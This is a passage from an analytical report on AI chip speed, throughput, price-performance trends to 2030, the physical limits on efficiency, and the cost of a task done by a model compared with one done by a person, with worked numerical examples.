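The other option is to split every layer over all 256 chips. Reading the weights then takes less than 0.8 microseconds per token, but the chips have to combine their results before the next step can start. If the model has 60 layers and the chips exchange results twice in each:

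0.8 + 120 × 0.35 ≈ 43 microseconds per token, or about 23,000 tokens per second

Nearly all of that time is delay on the links. Links with more bandwidth would hardly help, because the messages are tiny. If a layer's result is 5,000 bytes, a chip that can send 2.5 trillion bytes a second needs only 2 nanoseconds to send it, but the result still takes 350 nanoseconds to arrive.

NVIDIA uses the second arrangement and describes two ways the Groq rack keeps the delays short. On an ordinary network, a chip sends a request before sending data, another chip confirms that it is ready, and the data may have to queue for the link. On the Groq rack, the compiler, the program that prepares the model to run, schedules in advance the clock cycles on which each piece of data will leave and arrive. The chips also start sending a result once they have 320 bytes of it, instead of waiting for the whole multiplication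 to finish.

Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on this rack in August 2026, running Gemma 4 31B on requests that each included about 100,000 tokens of text. The next-fastest public service reached 870. At 3,431, each token takes 291 microseconds, almost seven times the result of the second sum. Little of that time goes on arithmetic, since the rack can do 315 × 10^15 operations a second and a token needs only 62 billion, which takes 0.2 microseconds. The length of the text made little difference, as the speed was 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of text. Most of the extra time probably goes on coordination, such as passing data through several chips.

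This measurement doesn't prove that splitting the layers made the rack faster, because 3,431 is also below the 4,400 of the first arrangement. Nvidia's own tests are better evidence. The rack's median speed was 4,767 tokens a second on a set of coding questions, and it reached 10,996 in a demonstration on stage. Chips working one after another could not go that fast with one byte per weight and one token per pass.

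The test conditions favoured the rack. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another to a private service with no other users, and took the median. The public services in the comparison were serving many customers at once. Running the rack the way it was tested would use 256 chips to serve one person.

This test doesn't show how fast the rack would run the largest models. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fill about eight racks, and delays between racks may be longer than delays inside one. Nvidia's result for a model with 2 trillion weights, running on Groq chips together with its newest GPUs, is a projection.

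### Frontier models on Cerebras hardware

Cerebras addresses the same problem by making a whole silicon wafer into one chip with 44 billion bytes of SRAM. Chip makers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second, about half that of the Groq rack. The design's weak point is the connection between wafers, which carries only 150 billion bytes a second.

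In August 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. The standard service therefore runs at roughly 54 tokens a second, again close to Erdil's number.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and this one runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as the standard mode. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the GPUs. So a large gain in serial speed does not always require a more specialised chip.

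Cerebras has also provided an unusually direct test of what clock speed adds. Its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, uses wafers with the same number of transistors, cores and bytes of memory as the previous version. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, The Register concluded that Cerebras had mainly raised the clock from about 1.4 billion to 2.8 billion cycles a second. Arithmetic capacity doubled, and so did memory bandwidth, because on-chip memory runs on the same clock. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the tokens per second for each user also doubled, but that the system uses much more power.

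Published speeds for one model show a smaller gain. Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss 120B in August 2025, and Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* gives just over 4,400 for the CS-4, an increase of 47%. The figures are from different dates and perhaps different settings, so they are only a rough check. Still, they suggest that some of the time per token doesn't depend on the clock, even on this hardware.

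For the largest models, the links between wafers matter more. Cerebras (2026) says the CS-4 can write over 1,000 tokens a second with models of more than 10 trillion weights, which is an extrapolation from its own tests. At one byte per weight, 10 trillion weights fill 228 wafers. The CS-4 has cut the delay between wafers from 5 microseconds to 2, so a token spends:

227 × 2 = 454 microseconds on the links

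A speed of 1,000 tokens a second allows 1,000 microseconds per token, which leaves 546 after the link delay. With the old links, the delay alone would have been 1,135 microseconds, so no clock speed could have met the target.

### How fast people read, speak, type and think

An adult reads about 240 English words a minute silently, speaks about 150 and types about 50. A token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so these rates are easy to compare with a model's:

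| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 50 | 1.1 |
| Person speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
| Person reading | 240 | 5.3 |
| Model at Erdil's speed | 2,250 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 34,000 | 750 |
| Gemma 4 31B on the Groq rack | 154,000 | 3,431 |

An ordinary model writes about 45 times as fast as a person types, and the Groq rack writes about 3,100 times as fast. Both ratios are far below ten million. Fifty tokens a second is more than nine times human reading speed, though Erdil describes it as not too far from that speed.

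Writing speed may be a poor measure of thinking speed. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In one of their examples, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates in speech, memory contests and video games, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

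At one bit per character, a token of about four characters carries four bits. Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second is then 2.5 tokens a second, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is 300 times faster. But their figure covers only the choices a brain produces, not the work behind them. An accountant may look at an invoice for three seconds and say "that's a duplicate". Those few tokens depend on what she knows about the client. A reasoning model might write 2,000 tokens before reaching the same conclusion, which would take 40 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

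Erdil puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate, and a leading model at 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A model running at the brain's rate could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. People speak about three tokens a second, so either the brain does far more computation per word than a model does or most of its computation does not produce words. Erdil concludes that today's models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

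That goes too far, because people often care how long a chain of steps takes. Suppose someone reacts to an event in 0.3 seconds. Even the fast-spiking neurons that average 338 firings a second could fire only about 100 times in that time, so the brain has to produce its response in roughly 100 consecutive steps, though a huge number of neurons can work in parallel at each step. A pass through a 100-layer model has a similar number of consecutive steps and takes 20 milliseconds at Erdil's speed and about 0.3 milliseconds on the Groq rack. By this rough measure, the machines are 15 and 1,000 times faster than the person, but nobody knows whether a step in the brain achieves as much as a step in the model.

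Models also differ in how many tokens they need. When GitLab, which makes software for programmers, tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks, a typical run took 43.4% less time than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. But it also solved fewer of the tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7%. Per solved task, Astra took about 31% less time, not counting the time people would spend finding and fixing the failures. Forecasters should therefore time whole tasks and count only the ones the model gets right.

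### Serial speed against throughput

A chip that serves one user as fast as possible wastes most of its capacity. Suppose an H100 runs the 31-billion-weight model, and each request has its own half-billion-byte record of the text so far. On every pass, the chip reads the weights once for all requests, plus each request's record. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so it can be left out of the calculation.

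| Requests at once | Billion bytes read per pass | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 | 36 | 93 | 930 |
| 98 | 80 | 42 | 4,100 |

The chip's memory is full when it handles 98 requests at once. Each user then gets 42 tokens a second, close to what ordinary services offer, and the chip produces 39 times as many tokens per second as it would for one user. If the operator serves only 10 users at once, each gets answers about 2.2 times as fast, but each token costs 4.4 times as much to produce.

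Xie, Nanos and Kan compare the choice between total throughput and speed per user to the choice between a bus and a Ferrari. How much throughput a system loses by serving each user faster also depends on the hardware. In their tests, Nvidia's GB300 system had 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each received 120. A single figure for a new chip's improvement can therefore mislead a forecaster who doesn't know what serial speed the work requires.

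AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $25 if the customer can wait, and $100 for Fast mode. Paying more doesn't always guarantee a particular speed. OpenAI makes no commitment on response times for GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*.

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. Xie and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that it made up 80% of their firm's AI spending in April 2026. Many of the firm's engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. By May the fast mode had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, while the standard mode ran at about 40.

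Paying the premium can make sense when a well-paid person is waiting. Suppose the accountant, whose time costs $60 an hour, waits ten minutes while a model writes 24,000 tokens at 40 a second. The tokens cost 60 cents at a standard price of $25 per million, and $3.60 in fast mode. If fast mode is 2.5 times as fast, she saves six minutes, worth $6, for an extra $3. If it is only 1.75 times as fast, she saves 4.3 minutes, worth about $4.30, for the same extra $3. If she leaves the model running overnight, the extra speed saves her no working time.

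Operators can reduce the trade-off by splitting the job between different kinds of chips. For example, Cerebras and Nvidia have begun using Nvidia GPUs to process requests and Cerebras wafers to generate the answers. Nvidia combines its GPUs with Groq racks in a similar way.

### Amdahl's law and the rest of the task

Even a very fast model has to wait for other things. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a model's output takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by:

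1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose an agent takes 100 minutes to fix an error in a company's payroll software. It spends 60 minutes writing tokens, 15 waiting for tests to run, 5 waiting for other tools, and 20 waiting for the payroll manager to answer a question. Writing tokens takes 60% of the time, so p is 0.6.

| Speed of the model's output | Minutes for the whole task | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
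| Standard | 100 | 1 |
| 2.5 times faster | 64 | 1.6 |
| 8 times faster | 47.5 | 2.1 |
| 14 times faster | 44.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 million times faster | 40 | 2.5 |

Bostrom's full factor of ten million would make this task only two and a half times as fast. Running at 14 times standard speed saves almost 56 minutes, and any further increase can save only about 4 more. At that point, speeding up the tests makes more sense. If the tests and tools ran twice as fast, the task would take 34 minutes, including the manager's 20. A forecaster should therefore find out how much of the original time each kind of waiting takes before multiplying by a chip's speed.

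In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), Cerebras reports that the Ultrafast version finished GDPval tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, with no loss of quality. If its output was the full 14 times faster, Amdahl's formula implies that writing tokens took up about 88% of the original time. That share is high, probably because GDPval tasks don't involve waiting for a client. Work that involves waiting for emails, approvals and missing receipts would speed up much less.

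Faster output may also shorten the human part of a job. When an agent takes half an hour, the person who gave it the task moves on to something else and later has to remember what she asked for. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher, Jeffrey Wang, who says his tasks now finish before he can switch to other work. OpenAI expects its researchers, who often run a batch of experiments overnight, to fit several rounds into one working day. That will be possible only if the experiments are short enough, because a faster model doesn't shorten an eight-hour experiment.

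A buyer can also use the speed to get better work instead of quicker work. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, argues in The Next Web's report that a system 30 times faster gives an agent room for over ten times as much reasoning, checking or tool use. In the payroll example, a model 14 times faster could write 14 different fixes in its 60 minutes. This would help most where a program can pick the best fix, and payroll software has tests that can do much of that. But each fix needs its own 15-minute test run, so the company would have to run the tests side by side on more computers or wait three and a half hours. Without such tests, the model would have to judge its own drafts, which models did badly in Epoch AI's trials.

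## Estimate how fast chips will improve and where the limits lie

The speeds in the last section are for chips that companies could buy or test in 2026. A forecast for 2030 also needs an estimate of how much better chips will be by then, which is a separate question from how many there will be.

### How much more a dollar buys each year

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Its researchers collected prices and quarterly sales for 24 accelerators. For each quarter, they divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

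performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Chip performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, measured on the bit-adjusted scale that Epoch AI uses to compare chips. Fitting an exponential curve to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

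Using only the first and last quarters would give a lower rate, about 40% a year. The curve is steeper because most of the improvement came in the second half of the period. Twelve quarters is a short record, but a longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers 37 times as much per dollar as the P100 did in 2016:

37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49, or 49% a year

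The gains came in spurts because the average moves only when buyers switch chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), and performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year. Part of that gain came from Nvidia charging less for the same chip. Nvidia then began selling its Blackwell generation, and by the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. Performance per dollar had been roughly doubling each year. With the switch nearly complete, growth slowed again, to less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters.

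### Why peak arithmetic misleads for agents

An agent working on a long task keeps going back to the same text, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the steps it has already taken. The chip saves the intermediate results in memory so that it doesn't have to process this text again at every step. In a test that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built from recorded coding sessions, saved results covered over 95% of the text the model needed. Each step therefore needs little arithmetic, but the chip needs room for the saved results and has to read them for every new token.

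*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of saved text and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article from the Russian technology outlet iXBT. The score therefore depends on memory size and speed and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. By this measure, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed is only about two and a half times that of one H200.

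The number of agents that a set of chips can serve can grow by more than any one specification improves. In an invented example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights runs on eight chips, and each agent's saved text takes up 13 billion bytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 billion bytes of memory. The weights fill 1,000 billion of that, which leaves room for 9 agents. Eight GB300s have about twice as much memory, 2,304 billion bytes, which leaves room for 100 agents, or eleven times as many.

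The H200's owner could narrow that gap by spreading the same weights over 16 chips. They would then have room for 96 agents, or 6 per chip instead of about 1, and the GB300's advantage would fall to roughly double. Comparisons between the two chips therefore depend heavily on the test and the set-up:

| What the test measures | GB300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, per chip | 2.5 times |
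| Inference Performance Index, per chip | 8 times |
| Agents served at once in AA-AgentPerf, per megawatt | 20 times |
| Tokens on fixed-length requests, per megawatt | up to 40 times |
| Agents served at once in AA-AgentPerf, per chip | 41 times |

Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test replays real coding-agent sessions and adds agents until the system misses the speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. Artificial Analysis warns that the H200s might have supported more agents with a different set-up. The fixed-length result comes from NVIDIA, which describes that test as less representative of agents, whose requests vary in length and pause while tools run.

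Epoch AI expects the next step to be smaller. Using a model, it estimates that Nvidia's VR200, a chip from the new Vera Rubin generation, will serve 2.2 times as many agent requests as a GB300. The step to Blackwell was unusually large because Nvidia added circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and closely linked 72 chips in one rack, up from eight in an H200 server. Vera Rubin builds on a generation that already has both features.

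Nvidia's own figures for the same step vary widely. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports up to twice the GB300's speed per chip in training, and a preliminary result of over ten times the output per watt on an agent test. Elsewhere Nvidia advertises up to 30 times per megawatt. Ratios this high usually come from comparing the systems at a serial speed that the older one can barely reach, where it can serve very few users. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 is better for forecasting ordinary use.

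Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, the total agent capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The same amount of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Most of this gain came from Blackwell chips, which had 50% of the arithmetic but 73% of the agent capacity. Growth is likely to slow, since the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier.

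When Epoch AI checked its predictions against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. The index doesn't account for immature software or for how efficiently a particular model runs. An agent count based on it would therefore be about double the real number, at least for Kimi K3. The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 holds only if the H200 also delivers about half its predicted output. If the H200 performs as predicted, the advantage is about fourfold.

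### Where the past gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of these gains in a 2023 talk. He estimated that inference performance per chip had risen about a thousandfold in ten years, and divided the gain into four factors:

16 (simpler number formats) × 12.5 (more work per instruction) × 2 (skipping zeros) × 2.5 (better transistors) = 1,000

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) confirms that the same chips run much faster with smaller number formats. On average, they ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers in matrix units as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. For the H100, the figures were 15 and 30 times. Only part of the gain comes from using fewer bits, because matrix units are also designed specifically for matrix multiplication.

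Dally's figure of 2.5 probably understates the contribution of transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as the chip at the start of his comparison, and Nvidia needed them to build the matrix units whose gains he credits to better instructions. Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance, which gained nothing from simpler formats, still doubled every 2.3 years. Larger chips and higher power also contributed to that growth, so the share due to smaller transistors alone is hard to estimate.

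Chips are already close to the accelerator wall (the limit on gains from specialisation) for number formats and instructions, so designers can gain little more from either. Skipping calculations that involve zeros helps only when developers have prepared a model's weights for it, and most models don't use it.

Better transistors are the most repeatable source of gains, but by Dally's figure they improved performance by only about 10% a year. To sustain 49% a year, chip makers will need other improvements, such as faster memory, more chips in one package and quicker links. These have less obvious limits than the number of bits, but their cost reduces the gain per dollar.

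Competition could also provide a one-time gain by lowering prices. If it reduced the profit margin on a chip from 70% of its price to 40%, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double without any change in the chip.

### Energy efficiency and the physical limits

Epoch AI found in 2023 that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years, or grew about 26% a year, for 32-bit arithmetic. Newer estimates are higher. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that 16-bit performance has grown by 43% a year and energy efficiency by 40%.

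Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency is improving depend heavily on the starting year, because a trend line that starts before Nvidia added matrix units includes a jump that the company can't repeat. Nvidia's P100 did about 0.07 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt in 2016. A year later the V100, its first chip with matrix units, did 0.42 trillion, six times as many. The H100 reached 1.41 trillion in 2022, an increase of 28% a year since the V100.

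The most basic limit on efficiency is Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit. A 16-bit multiplication passes through something like a thousand logic gates, so if each gate erases one bit, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−18 joules. The H100 uses 700 watts for 989 trillion operations a second:

700 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation

That is more than 200,000 times the minimum, but no ordinary transistor could get close to it. Heat makes electrons move at random, and a switch that used only Landauer's minimum would often flip by accident. The chance of an accidental flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the switch and kT, a measure of the heat, is about 4 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, so there are up to 1.6 × 10^20 chances for an error each second. To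 keep errors down to about one a second:

E ≈ ln(1.6 × 10^20) × kT ≈ 46 kT

This is about 67 times Landauer's minimum, before the chip has moved any data.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) gives a fuller estimate of the efficiency limit for CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit that nearly all of today's chips use. It adds up the energy for switching transistors, the losses in the wires and the current that leaks through transistors that are off. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The inputs are uncertain, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower.

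Chips would be 200 times as efficient as in 2023 by about 2039 if efficiency improved by 40% a year, and by about 2046 if it doubled every three years. Even at the faster rate, they would be only about 10 times as efficient by 2030, leaving room for a further 19-fold improvement. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop progress before 2030, though the remaining gains may get steadily more expensive. For the 40% trend to continue until 2045, chips would need a new kind of transistor or circuit.

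Moving data is the more immediate problem. Smaller transistors use less energy to switch, but sending a signal along a millimetre of wire takes about as much as before, because the wire's capacitance per millimetre hardly changes when engineers make it thinner. Sending one bit one millimetre takes roughly 0.1 picojoules, so moving a 16-bit number 10 millimetres across a chip takes about 16 picojoules. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules in total for the average operation, which is possible only because it uses each number many times after moving it.

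Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow 11-fold over eight years, and memory capacity and bandwidth would grow 4-fold.

The links between chips cause a similar problem in large groups. Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, argues that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works for Panmnesia, which develops such links and so has an interest in the claim, but the Groq rack's long waits for data support it.

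*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the amount of arithmetic needed per byte of memory varies a lot between types of agent, such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer. Using chips suited to each part of the work could therefore bring further gains even if each chip improved slowly.

### What AI has added to chip design

AI already helps design chips. In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that can take engineers months. Google has since used it for several generations of TPU. A team at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did as well or better, but Google replied that the team had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier designs. In 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in one of the TPU's arithmetic circuits,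 and engineers put the simpler version into a chip then in development.

Amazon described a larger effort in December 2026. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that teams of AI agents worked on the company's next accelerator, Trainium4. They ran hundreds of experiments in parallel while automatic checks confirmed that each design worked. In about a week they finished work that had taken engineers months, and produced a circuit nearly 30% more energy-efficient.

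The 30% applies to one circuit, and Amazon hasn't announced how much of the chip's power that circuit uses. If it uses a tenth, the chip's total power use falls by a little over 2%. The time saved could matter more. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and offers 2.2 times as much performance per dollar, which is growth of 49% a year. If AI cut the wait to 18 months with the same gain each time, growth would rise to 70% a year.

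That is an optimistic assumption, because part of each generation's gain comes from new manufacturing processes and faster memory, which other companies develop on their own schedules. Building and testing the chip also takes months after the design is done. AI has clearly made some design work much faster, but there is no separate effect visible yet in the price-performance trend.

### Projecting price-performance to 2030

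At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the average dollar bought about 2.32 times as much computing capacity as a dollar spent on an H100 at $26,000. One H100's worth of capacity therefore cost about $11,200. For the end of 2030, the calculation is:

cost in 2030 = $11,200 / (1 + yearly growth)^5

| Yearly growth | Improvement by end of 2030 | Bit-operations per second per dollar | Cost of one H100's worth |
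|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 4.7 times | 6.5 × 10^12 | $2,400 |
| 49% | 7.3 times | 1.0 × 10^13 | $1,500 |
| 66% | 12.6 times | 1.8 × 10^13 | $890 |

Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover only the chip, not the server, building or electricity. The range covers only the uncertainty about the trend from 2023 to 2025, and the trend itself could change. The lower half of the range looks more likely because the gain from number formats is running out and Epoch AI expects a smaller improvement from Vera Rubin. Faster design or lower profit margins could push the result up.

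Forecasters go badly wrong when they extrapolate from one generation of chips. In the same series of chips, growth of 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 implies a 1.3-fold improvement over five years, while the yearly doubling during the switch to Blackwell implies 32-fold. A trend should therefore cover at least two full generations, preferably more.

The table causes a different error because it lists peak capacity, and chips do less in practice. Epoch AI's 2023 study cites estimates that AI training typically uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak arithmetic. If that share stays the same, the growth rate is still right, but a dollar buys much less work than the table suggests. If memory keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic, the share will drop and the growth rate will be too high as well. For agents, a forecaster should start from measured output on long tasks and apply the trend to that.

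Forecasters can also easily count part of the same gain twice, because software often improves a chip's results long after it goes on sale. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system ran one model 2.7 times as fast as it had six months earlier, on the same hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* found software gains of about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for Nvidia in a later round of training tests. The double counting happens when a forecaster compares a new chip running the latest software with an old chip's original score, and then adds a separate allowance for better software.

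Broader trends also already include the improvement in each chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the price of AI output has fallen 13 times a year for a fixed score on a science test. Multiplying that 13 by 1.49 to allow for better chips would overstate the fall in price by 49% after one year, and more than sevenfold after five.

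## Work out what a task costs a machine and a person

Cheaper chips make a model cheaper to run, but comparing the price of tokens with an hourly wage leaves out the cost of checking, failed attempts and missed errors.

### The cost of an accepted result

The figure to compare with a person's cost is:

cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of acceptance + expected cost of missed errors

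Dividing the cost of producing and checking one attempt by the chance of acceptance accounts for failed attempts. If a checker accepts 60% of attempts, the firm pays for an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, attempts for each result it can use.

Suppose a company wants a monthly profit and loss report with notes on anything unusual. An accountant who costs $60 an hour needs three hours, so her report costs $180. An agent doing the same job reads a million tokens, counting the text it rereads at each step, and writes 100,000. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so each attempt costs $6. The accountant spends 30 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $30, and accepts 60% of them. In 2% of the reports she accepts, she misses an error that later costs $500 to fix:

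($6 + $30) / 0.6 + 0.02 × $500 = $70

The machine's report is $110 cheaper than hers. Tokens account for only $10 of the $70, checking for $50 and missed errors for the other $10. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| What changes | Cost per accepted report |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 |
| Tokens cost a tenth as much | $61 |
| The agent uses ten times as many tokens | $160 |
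| Checking takes 15 minutes | $45 |
| Checking takes an hour | $120 |
| The accountant accepts 90% of attempts | $50 |
| The accountant accepts 30% of attempts | $130 |
| She misses a $500 error in 10% of reports | $110 |

Halving the checking time saves $25, while a tenfold cut in token prices saves only $9. Token prices matter much more when the agent uses a lot of tokens. If it uses ten times as many, tokens account for $100 of the $160 total, and a tenfold price cut brings the total back to $70.

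The checking time in this example may be too low. GDPval's experts took 27% as long to review a task as to do it. At that rate, checking a three-hour report would take about 49 minutes, which would raise the cost to $101.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more overall. Hindustan Times' *How the AI Boom Ends* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 to $2 per million input tokens for some models, while comparable Chinese models cost 6 to 12 cents. Switching to a model at a tenth of the price would save the company money only if the accountant accepted more than 51% of the new model's attempts. Below that, the extra checking would cost more than the company saved on tokens.

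The wage affects the cost of both reports, because the person who checks the machine's report earns it too. At $60 an hour, the machine's report costs 39% as much as the person's. At $20 an hour, the machine's report costs about $37 and the person's $60, so the ratio rises to 61%. Low-paid work is therefore harder to undercut, even when a machine does it equally well.

Missed errors can outweigh everything else if they are serious enough. If each one cost $6,000 instead of $500, the machine's report would cost $180, the same as the accountant's. This assumes she never makes such errors herself. A fair comparison would add the expected cost of her mistakes to the cost of her report.

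### What Joules-to-GDP measured

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured most of the machine's cost of doing real assignments. They ran five open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the 220 public tasks from GDPval. They ran the models on chips they rented, so they could measure the energy use directly.

The researchers valued a result by multiplying the hours an expert had taken by the median wage in that occupation. They credited a model with the full amount if a judge scored its work as a win or tie, and with nothing if it lost. They then subtracted the cost of renting the hardware and averaged the net values, giving more weight to large sectors and occupations.

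They ran the tasks in batches of 20 and recorded the energy used by the accelerators, ordinary processors and memory, including while the model waited for its tools. They divided the power at each moment equally among the tasks still running. The total excludes cooling and the rest of the building.

| Model | Value of work per task | Machine cost | Minutes | Energy (megajoules) | Net value per megajoule |
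|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 | $1.92 | 22.7 | 0.430 | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $67.81 | $4.12 | 51.0 | 0.516 | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41.38 | $0.86 | 7.7 | 0.097 | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $39.73 | $1.98 | 22.2 | 0.137 | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35.88 | $1.12 | 15.3 | 0.103 | $336 |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the most net value, at $74.19 − $1.92 = $72.27 per task. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much with 23% of the energy. A firm with a fixed list of tasks therefore gets more from GLM 5.2, while a data centre with plenty of work but limited electricity gets 2.5 times as much from Gemma. The comparison doesn't fully separate the models from their hardware, because GLM 5.2 ran on eight H200s and the others on eight H100s.

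The 0.43 megajoules GLM 5.2 uses is about 0.12 kilowatt-hours, which costs just over a cent at the average American industrial electricity price. The total machine cost is under 3% of the value of the work, so a chip that made GLM 5.2 ten times cheaper to run would add only $1.73 to the $72.27.

Moving Qwen3.6-27B from one H100 to eight cut the average time per task by 22%, from about 65 minutes to 51, but used 3.2 times the energy. The gain was small because the chips had to wait for one another and for the agent's tools. The machine cost per task rose from $0.71 to $4.12, partly because the two figures use different cloud companies' prices.

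Net value per megajoule also varied by chip. Running on a single accelerator, Qwen3.6-27B produced $536 per megajoule on an Nvidia B200, $402 on an Nvidia H100 and $124 on an AMD MI350X.

Results varied widely between kinds of work. Compared with experts working alone, GLM 5.2 did as well or better on 96% of concierge and recreation tasks, 57% of business and financial tasks and 28% of healthcare tasks. Engineering brought the most net value per task, at $205, and sales the least, at $23. Each occupation has only five tasks, so a result such as 40% for accountants means two successes out of five.

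The judge was another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Random disagreements would partly cancel out, but leniency towards machines would not. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed more than twice as many projects by newer models as people did. If a fifth of GLM 5.2's successes were really failures, and those tasks were worth as much as the rest, the value of its work would fall to about $59 per task.

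### Checking and second attempts

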